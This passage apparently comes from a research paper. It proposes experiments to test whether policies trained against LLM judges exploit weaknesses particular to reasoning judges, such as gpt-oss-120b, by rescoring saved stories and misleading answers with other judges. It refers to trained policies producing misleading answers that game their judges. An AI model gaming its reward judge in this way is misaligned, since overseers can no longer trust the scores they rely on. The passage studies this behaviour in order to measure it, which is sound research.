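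Each judge would train several policies with different random seeds. Two reference judges, one that reasons and one that gives only verdicts, would rate the policies' answers, as would people who don't know which policy wrote each one. If the outcome depends on how closely a judge resembles the reference judge, the ranking of the policies should change with the reference judge. If the ranking stays the same and people agree with it, comparing the second and third judges would show the effect of reasoning, and comparing the first and second would show the effect of the training method. The fourth judge would show whether imitating good reasoning helps when that reasoning reveals nothing about the reference judge's tendencies.

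Part of this requires no new training. Raychev and colleagues saved their policies' stories every ten steps, so a reasoning judge trained on the same Reddit votes could rate them again. Liu and colleagues could score the misleading answers with their 14-billion-parameter verdict-only judge. Low scores would mean the policies had found a weakness of judges that reason like gpt-oss-120b, while high scores would mean the weakness extends to judges that don't reason.
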